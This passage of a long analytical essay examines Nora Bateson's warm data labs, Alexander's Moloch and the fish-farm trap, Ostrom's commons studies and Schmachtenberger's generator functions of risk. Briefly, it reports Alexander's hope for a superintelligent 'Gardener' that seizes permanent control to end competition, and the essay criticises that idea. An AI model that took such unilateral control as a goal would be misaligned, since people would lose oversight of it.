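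The booklet also lists seven criteria, which are more useful as advice to a researcher than as a definition. The researcher should ask who is observing and who paid for the work, gather several people's descriptions, and learn how those people get on with one another. The researcher should also expect patterns to change, since a formula that fits today may soon fail, and treat contradictions as clues to where a system will resist intervention. The remaining criteria are to study things both in context and separately, admit the blind spots of one's own culture, and attend to tone. At the school, a researcher who followed this advice might learn that the mother left the same school at fifteen and still dreads its office, or that the girl cannot bring herself to mention her brother to adults who only ask why she was away.

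### Transcontextual, symmathesy and aphanipoiesis

Gregory Bateson coined the word "transcontextual" for a group of "syndromes" connected with the double bind, as a passage his daughter quotes in *Aphanipoiesis* (2021) shows. He meant people for whom a falling leaf or a friend's greeting is never "just that and nothing more", and he thought this enriched some lives and confused others. His daughter treats this as a feature of all experience, not just a trait of certain people, and uses the word much more widely, for any description that follows something through several contexts at once. Her example is a friend who waves from across the street. The wave may be the first since a quarrel, a substitute for crossing the road, or a greeting to somebody else.

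In *Preparing for a Confusing Future*, Nora Bateson (2018) applies this to education. Employers demand certificates, certificates shape what schools teach, and schools teach children how to behave towards authority, so she thinks a new curriculum will achieve little by itself. The argument is a good warning against reforming one institution as if it stood alone, but it is less useful for deciding which connections matter. Both the history of education and the mother's shift are part of the context of the girl's absence, but only the shift explains why she was at home on Monday.

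Nora Bateson proposes the word "symmathesy", from the Greek for learning together, to replace "system" when the system is alive. In *Symmathesy*, she objects that talk of parts and wholes makes a family or a forest sound like an engine, whose parts do not learn from one another. For example, a girl who keeps missing school has learned that being late has worse consequences for her than being absent. Her mother has learned that a call from the school means trouble, and the staff have learned that the family doesn't answer the phone. Each lesson is reasonable given the others, and together they keep the girl at home, so replacing the attendance officer would not by itself undo them.

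She then applies the word so broadly that it loses much of this use. She writes that there is no difference between learning and life, and that living things are always learning. By that standard, a school in decline is learning as much as one that is recovering. She also rejects box-and-arrow diagrams and suggests that art may be the only true way to describe living complexity. But her father traced a disturbance from one labelled variable to the next, and four boxes and a few arrows would be enough to show how the detention contributes to the absence.

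The newest of the three words is "aphanipoiesis", from Greek roots for "unseen" and "make". She defines it as "an unseen coalescence toward vitality" and wanted it as a counterpart to "insidious", which describes harm that builds up unnoticed. She says that algebra lessons taught her to think in variables, but also how to deal with a teacher's authority, and that this later shaped how she treated employers and in-laws. Much of a change has already happened by the time anyone can measure it. If the girl's attendance improves in May, the reasons might include a tutor's joke in January and a chat between two mothers at a bus stop.

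This is plausible, and a fair criticism of people who credit the latest policy with every improvement. But Nora Bateson also calls the process neutral, and she asks how anyone could tell whether hidden experiences are combining towards healing or danger, but gives no test. If observers can recognise aphanipoiesis only after things have turned out well, they cannot use it beforehand to decide what to do.

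### Inside a Warm Data Lab

Nora Bateson (2020), in *Warm Data and Iced Lemonade*, names two ways of generating warm data: research on complex issues and a group conversation called the Warm Data Lab. The lab is much better known. According to the booklet, it takes two to two and a half hours and requires no special knowledge from participants.

The host introduces the idea, often through a personal story, then asks one question. Overbeek's *Some reflections on my first Warm Data Lab* describes a session in an Amsterdam community café that began with a story about a family holiday when he was ten. Mouazan's *Not All Knowing Wants to Be Measured* describes one in Ipswich that began with a story about her great-grandmothers and their outdoor toilets. Both hosts asked, "What is home in a changing world?"

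Participants then talk in small groups, each considering the question through one context. Overbeek's 25 guests sat in threes and fours, and their contexts were family, economy, ecology, education, culture, health and identity. People exchange stories and then move to another context. In the booklet's version, they choose where to start and move whenever they like. Nora Bateson advises hosts to keep the contexts at the same level of abstraction. Economy and health belong together, but adding "love" or "competition" would muddle the conversation.

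The movement matters because people carry one discussion into the next. At a lab in the invented school, the girl's mother might talk about her shifts under "economy", then hear a teacher under "family" recall walking his own sisters to school. Nobody has to propose a remedy. At the end, everyone gathers for a few minutes to share what they noticed. Hosts also call this stage the symmathesy. Overbeek and Mouazan both finished with a poem.

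The host does not need to record any of it. Nora Bateson writes that what people talk about hardly matters compared with how each of them privately connects the conversations, which a transcript would miss. Mouazan quotes some of her participants, including one who now understood home "from a different perspective", but she compares turning such remarks into data to bottling something that exists only in the air between people. A lab therefore leaves no data in the usual sense. A head teacher who attended would take home impressions, but there would be no results for anyone else to consult. The International Bateson Institute's research is not much easier to consult, since *About IBI* lists seminars, media and art exhibitions as the ways the institute presents its findings.

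The International Bateson Institute's Eventbrite profile lists over 1,000 groups in more than 40 countries and over 600 certified hosts. *Aphanipoiesis* gave the same figures for countries and hosts in 2021, so the count is probably several years old. The profile gives no figure for how many people attended or came back. Nora Bateson designed an online version, People Need People, in 2020 when the pandemic stopped travel. She had resisted the idea because she feared that the laughter and body language of meeting in person would be lost on a screen.

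### What she keeps from her father and what she changes

The lab follows Gregory Bateson's diagnosis closely. If conscious purpose narrows what people notice, a conversation with no goal might let them notice more. Nora Bateson describes the process as free of "conscious purpose or goals or defined outcomes". She adds a practice that a trained host can offer to the correctives he had hoped for, such as art and religion. She also keeps his emphasis on relationships over parts and, above all, his theory of the double bind, which she says she would choose if she could share only one theory with the world.

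Gregory Bateson and his colleagues developed the theory in the 1950s. In their best-known case, a young man recovering from schizophrenia hugs his mother when she visits him in hospital. She stiffens, and when he takes his arm away she asks whether he doesn't love her any more. She asks for affection but recoils when he shows it, so he is wrong whatever he does, and he can neither leave the relationship nor comment on the contradiction. Psychiatrists no longer think such messages cause schizophrenia, but the pattern also occurs outside the clinic. The girl's school tells her that it wants her there and punishes her when she arrives. If she points this out, a teacher may well call it insolence.

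In *Meeting Double Binds in the Polycrisis*, Nora Bateson (2023) says her father always intended a broader theory of learning, evolution and communication. She finds double binds throughout modern institutions. A patient cannot get treatment without a diagnosis, but the diagnosis separates one symptom from the rest of the patient's troubles and may later count against them with an employer. Some teenagers have a different doctor for each of several diagnoses, and in some countries the law forbids those doctors to talk to one another. Her central example is paid work, which people need in order to live but which leaves them no time to care for those they love.

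The last of these is a painful dilemma, but it lacks the contradictory message that made the hospital case a double bind. The difference affects what would help. She argues that changing structures or policies will not open the binds of social care unless the tone of communication in those services changes too. But she also mentions a friend who took leave from work to look after his ageing mother and, she notes, could afford to. Money loosened his bind, and paid leave might do the same for people without savings. A change of tone would do more for the girl, whose trouble comes partly from the message she receives through the detention.

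Nora Bateson thinks the way out of a double bind lies in a different context from the one where people are stuck, but she refuses to write a manual for finding it. She would rather families and communities practise improvising together before a crisis comes. Her father's theory offered things to look for in a particular case, such as a weakened loop or a warning signal that people had learned to ignore. She offers training in attention and leaves each group to find its own response.

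### Published uses and evaluations

There appears to be no published controlled study comparing people who took part in a warm data lab with similar people who didn't. *Introducing warm data* (Barlow and Wisdom, 2025) comes closest, but it is a one-page conference abstract in the journal *Rural and Remote Health*. In it, two Australian physiotherapists propose groups where health workers in remote places can talk about what their work is like for them. They report no participants, measurements or outcomes.

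Morales and Miedes (2024), in *Displacing the Mind to the Body*, report a June 2023 session in which 36 people at a business anthropology meeting in Mexico City combined warm data with Social Presencing Theater, where participants pose as a "sculpture" of a situation. They played eight roles in the troubles of consulting firms, among them the Earth, shareholders and the media. They first posed as the situation when stuck, then moved into a second pose that represented getting unstuck, and spoke a phrase for each. The shareholders' phrase changed from "I can't see" to "I want to share". Morales and Miedes interpret such changes as significant emotional and mental shifts.

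However, the facilitators had asked for a stuck scene followed by a better one, so more hopeful phrases were to be expected. The warm data conversation also cannot have produced the phrases, because it came after the theatre exercise. The session had no comparison group or follow-up, so it shows only that the two methods fit into one workshop and that people will take part.

Participants' accounts are more favourable. At Overbeek's lab, one man told a story he had rarely shared, and a woman in his group was shocked to realise how separate her life was from his. The booklet quotes David Jones of Microsoft, who says the lab changed his mind about whether technology is neutral and convinced him that people should ask whether some technologies should be built. These are the effects Nora Bateson hopes for. But the booklet is meant to promote the labs, and most of Overbeek's guests had already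 taken the warm data training. He had advertised to older people in the neighbourhood, but none came.

### Whether warm data can be tested

The obvious objection is that nobody can check warm data or compare one batch of it with another. If two hosts came away from the girl's school with opposite impressions, a third person would have no way to choose between them, given the booklet's claim that there is no objectivity.

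Nora Bateson replies that fixing warm data as a measure would remove what made it informative. In *Warm Data* (2022), she insists that it "must remain wild" and refuses to call the lab a tool. Insights often arrive later, in another conversation, and she doubts that most people would connect them with the lab. In *Aphanipoiesis*, she retells the old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. She thinks researchers who study only measurable outcomes make the same mistake.

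She is right about some kinds of measurement. If the school began scoring teachers on how many "relational conversations" they recorded, the teachers would soon keep the conversations short and spend more time on forms. The mother might never mention her fear of a fine to someone taking notes. But researchers still need a way to tell whether an account is right, and they can check it without turning it into a score, by asking the mother whether it is accurate or by looking for pupils it does not fit. The booklet's advice to use several observers, and to ask who they are and who paid them, is a start.

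Randomised trials are good at detecting effects that participants cannot trace, so her point about delayed insights is weaker than it looks. For example, forty volunteer schools could be paired, with a coin toss deciding which school in each pair holds a lab now and which waits a year. Researchers who don't know which schools had held the lab could later examine how each school handled its next ten cases of absence, and count how often staff asked about home, work and travel before punishing anyone. Participants would not need to remember the lab or credit it with any change, and nobody would need to record the conversation.

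Nora Bateson could answer that a lab affects every participant differently, so researchers might count the wrong thing. That is possible, and one disappointing trial would not settle the matter. But if the effects are so varied that they never show up in how a school treats absent pupils, the head has no reason to hold a lab to reduce absence. A lab might still be a good way to spend an evening. Bateson likens the experience to a meal or a friendship, and nobody asks for a trial of those. But the booklet does make a claim about results, because it offers labs to groups that want to get better at responding to complex problems.

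Her own theory also implies a need for comparison. She warns that a host with an agenda, or with too narrow a set of contexts, can turn the same process into propaganda and leave people more divided. By her account, participants would not notice this any more than they notice the good effects, so they would need evidence from outside the lab to know which kind they had attended.

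## Moloch: how competition traps people who see the danger

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) gives a reason to think that rivals would drive a company out of business if it let Bateson's Mr Smith act on his love of the river when making boardroom decisions.

The essay borrows a joke from the *Principia Discordia*, a spoof scripture. A man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting one another, and she asks what is wrong with that if it is what they want to do. When he says that everybody hates it, she tells him to stop. Alexander wanted to explain why people keep hurting one another even though they hate it.

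In his account, many parties compete on a single measure, such as profit, votes or number of offspring. Someone discovers a way to score higher by giving up something else that people value. Anyone who doesn't do the same falls behind or disappears. Once everyone left has made the same sacrifice, nobody has an advantage, and what they gave up does not come back. The process then repeats with another value until there is nothing left to trade away.

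He gives fourteen examples, from arms races and cancer to the US Congress. In one, rats on a fertile island have time to make art until their numbers reach the limit of the food supply. Some rats then give up art to spend every hour foraging. They raise more young, and within a few generations no rat makes art. In another example, a sweatshop owner would like to pay his workers more, but if he did, he would lose his customers to cheaper competitors.

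An incentive changes the owner's behaviour, whereas no rat has to change, because the rats that make art leave fewer descendants. This difference matters to anyone who hopes to escape the trap by making people wiser. A wise owner may ignore the incentive, but if he goes bankrupt, someone less scrupulous will take over his customers.

### The fish farms

Alexander's clearest example is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each owned by a different company. In clean water, each farm earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers the profit of every farm, including its own, by $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run, so if everyone filters, each farm earns $700.

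Then a farmer called Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and switches it off. His profit rises to $999, while everyone else's falls to $699. Other farmers notice and copy him.

| Farms that pollute | Monthly profit of a farm that filters | Monthly profit of a farm that pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

A farmer earns more by polluting, whatever the others do. Suppose that *k* of his 999 neighbours pollute. If he filters, he earns 1,000 − *k* − 300, or 700 − *k* dollars. If he doesn't, he saves the $300 but adds his own waste to the lake, so he earns 1,000 − (*k* + 1), or 999 − *k* dollars. The difference is $299 for every value of *k* (Alexander rounds it to $300), so the farmer's incentive to switch off his filter is the same however many of his neighbours he trusts to keep theirs on.

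Each time a farmer starts polluting, he gains $299 and the other 999 farms lose $1 each, or $999 in total. The early defectors come out ahead, because a polluter earns more than the original $700 as long as fewer than 300 farms pollute. Once 400 are polluting, Steve earns only $600, and he goes round the lake urging everyone to sign a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999. The others see this and the pact collapses.

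A sturdier pact is also possible with the same numbers. If nobody is filtering and a group of *m* farms begins to, each member earns *m* − 300 dollars. A group of 400 would earn $100 each instead of nothing, while the 600 farms outside it would earn $400 each. If the 400 agreed that the pact would lapse when anyone left, a member who left would go from $100 to nothing, so nobody would want to leave. But the other 399 could still earn $99 each by continuing to filter, so they might not carry out their threat to quit. The members would also need to know who was really filtering.

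### What holds the process back

Alexander asks why life has not already fallen to bare subsistence, and names four restraints, including surplus and physical limits. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it can feed without fighting, and he thinks the present age is a similar temporary period of plenty. Physical limits restrain exploitation because a slaveholder who starves his slaves and keeps them awake gets less work out of them.

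Competition can also reward giving people what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to please American coffee drinkers and offer terms that local people will accept. But this protection is fragile. If a pesticide raises the yield and makes the drinkers ill without their knowing why, competition will favour the plantations that use it. The last restraint is coordination, by which he means enforceable agreements. Governments enforce them on a large scale, and students enforce them by shunning cheats.

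He expects technology to weaken the first three, for example by replacing workers who need sleep with machines that don't. He has limited faith in the fourth, because the people who make and enforce rules also compete for votes and promotions. He hopes for a superintelligent machine, which he calls a "Gardener", that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition permanently.

Bateson would probably have thought this remedy worse than the problem. He thought the belief in unilateral control over nature was a root cause of the ecological crisis, and a Gardener would have such control over everything. Both men feared runaway processes, but Bateson wanted people to stop trying to control the whole, while Alexander wants something capable of controlling it to do so.

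### Seeing the trap from inside

The two diagnoses also differ on how much informing people would help. A farmer who sprays his field because he doesn't know that predators keep the pests down has a reason to stop once he finds out. Steve already knows what the waste does, and he explains it to everyone on the lake. His neighbours understand him, but each can still make $299 by ignoring him. Bateson mainly blames a failure to see the system, while people in a multipolar trap may see it clearly and still be unable to stop.

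This is a difference of emphasis, because Bateson knew about such races. In his essay on alcoholism, "The Cybernetics of 'Self'" (1971), he listed arms races as an example of symmetrical rivalry, along with boxing matches and keeping up with the neighbours. He also distrusted game theory, the mathematics people use to describe them. In a 1952 letter to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, he complained that applying game theory strengthens the players' acceptance of the rules and makes it harder for them to imagine other ways of dealing with one another.

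Bateson would ask why the thousand neighbours on the lake care only about the month's profit, as Alexander assumes they do. A farmer who swims in the lake with his children loses more than a dollar when it becomes polluted, and the table leaves this out.

### Incentives or minds

Writers on the metacrisis still disagree about which comes first. McGilchrist, Vervaeke and Schmachtenberger (2023) debate this at Merton College, Oxford, in *The Psychological Drivers of the Metacrisis*. John Vervaeke is a cognitive scientist who thinks modern societies suffer from a crisis of meaning because people no longer know where to go to learn wisdom.

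Schmachtenberger accepts that a narrow, grasping kind of attention does harm, and argues that it came to dominate through competition. A society that treats land as a commodity, people as a resource and religion as a tool for organising them will grow faster and win more wars, so its neighbours have to become more like it or lose. He says the values of Native Americans mattered little once colonists arrived with better weapons. He sees the same logic in climate change, which nobody seems able to stop even though nobody wants it.

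McGilchrist agrees with nearly all of this but puts his hope in self-restraint. He suggests that persuading about 3% of the world's influential people might be enough. Schmachtenberger doubts they can be persuaded, given what they did to become influential, and points out that a single defector can undo everyone else's restraint. In his view, "promoting wisdom where it will always lose game-theoretically is not that interesting."

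Vervaeke answers that people often don't act as game theory predicts. In an experiment he describes, one person can accept $20 while another gets $40, or refuse and leave both with nothing. He says many people refuse because they want to live in a just world. He overstates the result, since in most such experiments people accept a third of the money, and refusals become common only when the offer is nearer a fifth. But he is right that many people will give up money to punish unfairness.

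This helps less on the lake than it does between two people. Someone who refuses an insulting offer hurts only the person who made it. A farmer who switches off his filter to punish Mike takes $1 from Mike and $1 from each of 998 others, most of whom did nothing wrong. Because he also makes $299 by doing it, nobody watching could tell his protest from greed.

A modest amount of kindness would not be enough either. According to *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, niceness can triumph if people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. Suppose this means that a farmer counts each dollar his neighbours lose as five cents of his own. He then counts the harm from switching off his filter as a loss of about $50, but he still saves $299. He would have to count their dollars at about 30 cents each before he kept the filter running. If the lake had far fewer farms, even 30 cents would not be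 enough, because his waste would hurt fewer people. Snubs from his neighbours might do more to change his mind, but they are penalties, so they count as incentives.

Vervaeke's other example is Christianity, which taught people in the Roman Empire to value themselves and one another in a new way. Schmachtenberger replies that whenever a faith becomes able to move people, those who want power capture it, and he mentions the Inquisition. Vervaeke grants this but says some of the change lasted, because Romans commonly accepted the killing of unwanted infants and their descendants find it horrifying. Both are right about the history, which shows that a change in values can outlast its capture by the powerful, but not that it can stop a competitive race already under way.

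Other writers are firmer in putting minds and culture first. Stein, writing with Marc Gafni and Ken Wilber under the name David J. Temple, traces rivalry to a "global intimacy disorder", in which people treat one another and nature as instruments. Rufus Pollock and Rosie Bell, in *From Polycrisis to Metacrisis* (2025), argue that modern beliefs lie deeper than collective action problems. According to the summary of their paper in *Metacrisis*, these include the belief that humans are separate from nature, individualism and faith in material progress. But states engaged in ruinous arms races long before the modern era, so such beliefs cannot be necessary for a trap, though they may make traps more common.

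Writers who look for psychological causes also disagree about what those causes are. Vervaeke thinks people have too little meaning in their lives, while Rowson told The Jim Rutt Show that if anything they have too much. Rowson does, however, see psychology as compatible with game theory. According to *Metacrisis*, he holds that collective action problems themselves have emotional and educational roots, and he cites the work of Elinor Ostrom.

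Schmachtenberger's position is also milder than his most quotable lines suggest. He agrees with McGilchrist that reducing particular harms will achieve little unless wisdom grows too. He insists only that wisdom must be able to restrain people who seek power, which itself requires power. The remaining dispute is whether people can change the rules they live under before they have changed themselves.

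### What Ostrom found

Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades studying people who faced this problem with pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared groups that had kept a shared resource going for generations with groups that had ruined theirs.

One of the successes is Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps whose farmers share a summer pasture. Each farmer would gain by grazing an extra cow, but all would lose if everyone did. A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send up more cows than he can feed through the winter. The villagers count the cows as they leave for the mountain, and everyone has a reason to watch the count because it also decides each family's share of the cheese. The official who fines offenders may keep half the money.

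Ostrom drew eight design principles from such cases. Lasting arrangements set clear limits on who may use the resource, their rules suit local conditions, and users have a say in changing those rules. Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves, penalties start small and rise with repeated offences, and there are easy ways to settle disputes. Outside authorities respect the group's right to organise. Where the resource is large, small groups operate within larger ones. Alexander's lake has a fixed set of farms and a pact that the farmers wrote themselves, but Mike exploits its lack of monitors and penalties.

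The fishery at Alanya in Turkey is better evidence in the dispute over causes, because the rules there changed while the people stayed the same. In the early 1970s about a hundred fishermen were competing for the best spots, sometimes violently. Their cooperative tried different schemes for more than a decade. Under the one they settled on, the fishermen draw lots each September for named sites, and each boat moves one site east every day. In January they reverse direction, as the migrating fish do. Anyone who takes a good spot out of turn will meet the fisherman assigned to it, so the scheme needs no inspectors. Ostrom reports that breaches were rare and that the fishermen dealt with them at the local coffeehouse.

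The fishermen at Alanya needed a rule that made cheating pointless, not a new view of humanity's place in nature. This supports Schmachtenberger. But no ruler or Gardener imposed the rule. The fishermen had to keep talking through ten years of failed attempts, and incentives alone do not explain why they did.

Ostrom's laboratory work with James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) separates the two influences more clearly. Eight players repeatedly decided how heavily to draw on a shared resource. They earned much more when they could talk, even though talking didn't change the payoffs and their promises weren't binding. Being able to fine one another without talking helped much less, because the fines used up most of the gains. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best. This is good evidence for Rowson's claim that trust and understanding are part of the solution. But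 the change of mind was small. Players only had to make promises that others believed, and these worked best when backed by penalties.

These results do not transfer easily to the whole planet. Ostrom's groups ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people, usually neighbours who expected to live alongside each other for a long time. She classed even Alanya's fishery as fragile because it set no clear limit on who could join. At Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, trawlers and charter boats crowded in beside the small-scale fishermen, and the three groups never reached a workable agreement.

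### When the label explains something

"Moloch" has become a popular name, and El and Zou use it in their research on AI agents, *Moloch's bargain* (2025). Its popularity invites the objection that it can stand for anything bad. *Meditations on Mot* presents this objection as a dialogue. Carl blames nearly all suffering on Mot, the Canaanite god of death, who for him represents missing technology, from cures for diseases to flying cars. His friend protests that no force is holding technology back, because inventing things is simply hard. Carl agrees, and asks why cooperation can't simply be hard too.

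The comparison is fair. Large-scale cooperation is an achievement, and its absence needs no special cause. Carl's example is the limited liability company, an invention that made it easier for strangers to trust one another with money. He would keep Moloch as a rallying cry but stop using it as an explanation. Alexander says that nobody literally believes in the demon, and that imagining the system as a person helps people notice that no person is in charge. But he uses the name inconsistently. He says he "saw Moloch" while looking down on Las Vegas, yet he explains the city by quirks of the brain's reward circuits and uneven gambling laws. Those may explain Las Vegas even if there are no rivals who would all gain by stopping together.

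Calling a situation a multipolar trap is a narrower claim, and people can check it. The claim is true only if each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, and all of them would be better off if nobody defected. If either condition is false, the problem is something else, such as ignorance or a powerful party that likes things as they are.

The number of players also matters. Suppose that three companies each buy about 333 of the farms. A company that switches off one filter saves $300 but loses about $333, or $1 on each of its farms. Each company will therefore run all its filters, however greedy it is and whatever the other two do. Alexander uses the story to argue against libertarianism, but an economist could use the same figures to argue for selling the lake to a single owner.

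Monitoring and punishment can make polluting unprofitable. If inspectors catch one polluter in four each month and fine him $1,200, polluting costs $300 a month on average, $1 more than the polluter gains from it. If the waste is invisible, or if no one has the authority to collect a fine, polluting remains profitable.

The same test applies to Schmachtenberger's example of climate change. In the conversation with McGilchrist and colleagues, he says that countries can't price carbon properly because a rival such as China would then beat them economically. But the European Union has charged its heavy industry for carbon since 2005, and it now puts a similar charge on some imports, which reduces the advantage of producing elsewhere. China opened a national carbon market in 2021. Most carbon prices are still well below economists' estimates of the damage, so the temptation to hold back is real.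 But governments have already changed some of the payoffs, and cheaper solar power has changed others, so anyone who claims that countries are trapped has to specify which payoffs they mean and in what year.

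## Schmachtenberger's generator functions of existential risk

If governments priced carbon properly, Schmachtenberger would expect only brief relief, because the dynamics that produced climate change would soon produce another threat. He argues this in a short essay on his blog Civilization Emerging, *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, and at length in a three-part interview for the podcast Future Thinkers. The essay is undated, but Prljic (2019), in *Solving a generation functions of existential risk*, had recommended the interview on a discussion site by February of that year.

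The essay is less than a page long and runs several claims together. Set out separately, they are:

1. People, companies and states play win-lose games, in which they get ahead at the expense of others or of something everyone shares.
2. Technology multiplies the harm these games do, and its power grows exponentially.
3. Nobody can stop this growth or un-invent what already exists.
4. The world can absorb only so much harm. Win-lose games combined with exponential technology therefore destroy the civilization that plays them.
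5. People also replace complex natural systems with complicated built ones, which cannot repair themselves. The built world becomes more fragile, and weakens the natural world it depends on, until it collapses.
6. Behind both dynamics is a mismatch. Science has given people a good theory of causation, and so great power, but they have no equally good theory of choice to guide its use.
7. Every existential or catastrophic risk that humans cause comes from the dynamics in premises 4 and 5.

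Schmachtenberger concludes that a civilization that leaves these dynamics in place will "inexorably self-terminate". Premises 4 and 5 are his two generator functions, which can be called "rivalry" and "fragility" for short.

### Rivalry with better tools

Animals also compete, yet ecosystems have lasted a very long time. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, Schmachtenberger explains why he thinks people are different, in an argument he partly credits to his colleague Forrest Landry. Lions and gazelles mutate at similar rates. When lions get slightly faster, they catch the slower gazelles and the faster gazelles breed, so neither species gets far ahead. The strongest lion is also not much stronger than an average one. People can use technology to gain power without waiting for their genes to change. A trawler crew with a mile-long net can catch fish far faster than fish can evolve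 to escape, and a president with nuclear weapons can kill vastly more people than an ordinary citizen can.

Rivals copy whatever works and improve on it, so no advantage keeps anyone safer for long, and each round of copying makes everyone more dangerous. For example, one country had nuclear weapons in 1945, and nine have them now.

This explains why the power to do harm grows, but technology also multiplies the power to prevent harm. The biology that could help someone design a pathogen also helps others design a vaccine. To support premise 4, Schmachtenberger needs a reason to expect harm to outpace protection. He tells Rutt in an interview that breaking things is much easier than building them, and he counts this as a third generator function, although it isn't in the essay. The notes for another podcast, Emerge, also refer to his "three generator functions."

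He then links the third function to the way people solve problems. They define a problem narrowly, and a solution powerful enough to solve it also affects many things they didn't consider. The plough relieved local famines but also helped turn farmland into desert. The internal combustion engine rid cities of horse manure but also led to oil spills and climate change. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* makes the same point about progress in general, arguing that people often harm the things their measure of progress leaves out.

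Schmachtenberger tries to make this exact with terms from computer science. He tells Rutt that inventing a technology is a problem of polynomial difficulty, meaning that the work grows fairly slowly with the problem's size, while checking its long-term safety is "NP-hard". NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as they grow. But the term applies only to precisely defined problems, and finding every harm an invention will ever do is not one. His comparison conveys that side effects are hard to foresee, but it doesn't prove anything stronger.

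Schmachtenberger's list of generator functions changes in other sources too. *Critical Factors*, a companion page on Civilization Emerging, includes perverse incentives, broken feedback loops and short-term incentives in decisions with long-term consequences. In the Future Thinkers interview, he adds that groups get worse at thinking together as they grow. He regards some of these as different views of the same dynamics, and they may be. But nobody can show that a list covers every risk until its contents are settled. He told Rutt that such a proof was possible for his three functions but would take longer than they had.

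### Complicated things and open loops

Schmachtenberger distinguishes complex things, which organise and repair themselves as skin does when it heals, from complicated things such as laptops, which people have to design, build and mend. He argues that people keep turning complex things into complicated ones, as when they cut down a tree to build a house.

He also distinguishes closed from open material loops. In a closed loop, material returns to where it came from, as when a fallen tree rots and feeds the next trees. The metals in a phone follow an open loop, from a mine to a factory to a drawer or a rubbish tip, and most are never used again. This empties the mine and fills the tip. Overfishing and plastic in the sea are problems at opposite ends of open loops, since people catch fish faster than they are replenished and leave plastic where nothing can process it. This is one of his most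 useful ideas, because anyone can apply it to a particular product by asking where each material comes from and where it ends up.

However, he exaggerates how completely nature recycles its waste. He told Future Thinkers that natural systems close all their loops, but coal is plant matter that never finished rotting. Over two billion years ago, microbes filled the air with waste oxygen, which was probably poisonous to much of the life around them. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) likens this event to the "grey goo" of science fiction, in which tiny self-copying machines overrun the planet.

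It also doesn't follow that a world full of complicated things must become fragile. A house can't mend its own roof, but the people who live in it can, so house and household together do repair themselves. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, takes up Schmachtenberger's claim and works out what it would require. Suppose that a system stops if any one of its *N* parts fails, and that the parts fail independently with probabilities *F*₁ to *F*ₙ. The chance that the whole system fails is then

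1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*ₙ).

If each part has a 1% chance of failing in a year, a system that needs all its parts has about a 10% chance of failing with ten parts and about 63% with a hundred. But if every part has an equally reliable backup that fails independently, the hundred-part system's chance of failing drops to about 1%. Complication is therefore dangerous mainly when builders install too few backups, or when the backups share a hidden weakness.

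Manheim gives reasons to expect both. Carmakers had tried to protect themselves against shortages, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they learned that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory. A company also has little reason to spend more on safety than it could itself lose, even if its failure would bring down many others. As a result, companies spend too little on safety. Fragility is therefore partly a result of rivalry, and the two generator functions are less separate than they look in the essay.

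Manheim also says the hypothesis would be wrong if new technologies in every critical system, such as farming and transport, came to favour robustness, if resources became so plentiful that robustness took up almost none of them, or if people got good at finding weak points in advance. Computer networks already seem to be a counterexample, since they keep running when individual machines break. Manheim answers that engineers designed them to survive expected faults, whereas an ecosystem can often survive unexpected ones because many different species fill similar roles. That is a fair reply, but engineers could still copy the ecosystem by using several different designs for the same task, which Manheim notes they seldom do.

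### Power and the theory of choice

In Premise 6, Schmachtenberger tries to identify a deeper cause of both generator functions. Technology turns a fist into a stone hammer, then a sword, then a gun. People can learn from physics how to hit harder, but not whom to hit or whether to hit anyone. He thinks whoever can pay for a technology decides its use, because people have no ethics as well grounded as their physics, and that those who decide are competing to win. He calls game theory the "default theory of choice".

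But game theory is compatible with ethics, since it works out what players will do given what they want, whether their aims are selfish or altruistic. People in a multipolar trap can also have a theory of choice. Alexander's fish farmers know what would be best for everyone and still pollute. Schmachtenberger's premise makes better sense if "theory of choice" includes ways for large groups to make decisions together, and he does speak of collective as well as individual choice. But premise 6 then restates the coordination problem in premise 1 without explaining it.

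### Comparison with Bateson

Schmachtenberger comes closest to Gregory Bateson in *Critical Factors*, where he writes that a regulating force can hold a disturbance in check up to a certain point, after which it reverses and a runaway begins. Bateson feared the same kind of threshold. The page also lists "broken feedback loops" as a generator function, a phrase that could summarize what Bateson said about killing the thrushes in an oak wood.

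By a loop, though, Bateson usually means a circuit in which an effect counteracts the disturbance that caused it, while Schmachtenberger usually means one in which material returns to its source. A system can have one kind without the other. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature while the boiler burns gas that is never replaced. A factory could recycle all its metal and still double its energy use every few years, with nothing to limit the growth. DDT did damage of both kinds, by building up in birds and by killing the predators of insect pests. Closing every material loop would have prevented the buildup but not necessarily the loss of predators.

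Two of Bateson's three root causes, technological progress and mistaken beliefs, have counterparts in Schmachtenberger's argument. The mistaken belief they share is that people can gain by harming things they depend on, which Schmachtenberger told Future Thinkers was a widespread kind of insanity. Schmachtenberger's generator functions include rivalry in place of Bateson's third cause, population growth. Bateson also listed the idea that people are at war with one another, but as an error they could give up. Schmachtenberger thinks this idea often describes their situation accurately, and that a group that gives it up alone may not survive.

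Bateson focused on changing attitudes partly because he thought nobody could stop technology, and Schmachtenberger focuses on rivalry for the same reason. Schmachtenberger writes of rivalry "multiplied by" technology, so removing either would eliminate the risk they create together. But he adds fragility as a separate route to collapse, so he cannot conclude, as Bateson did, that correcting one cause would be enough.

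Schmachtenberger's main additions to Bateson's ideas are game theory, which Bateson distrusted, and the power of small groups. Bateson worried about nations and companies, whereas Schmachtenberger worries that a few people, or even one, may soon be able to build a weapon that no police force could safely confront. His focus on global scale is only partly new, since Bateson was already discussing threats to human survival in 1970. Schmachtenberger adds that a collapse would spread because few regions could carry on alone. Making one laptop, for example, takes parts and materials from six continents.

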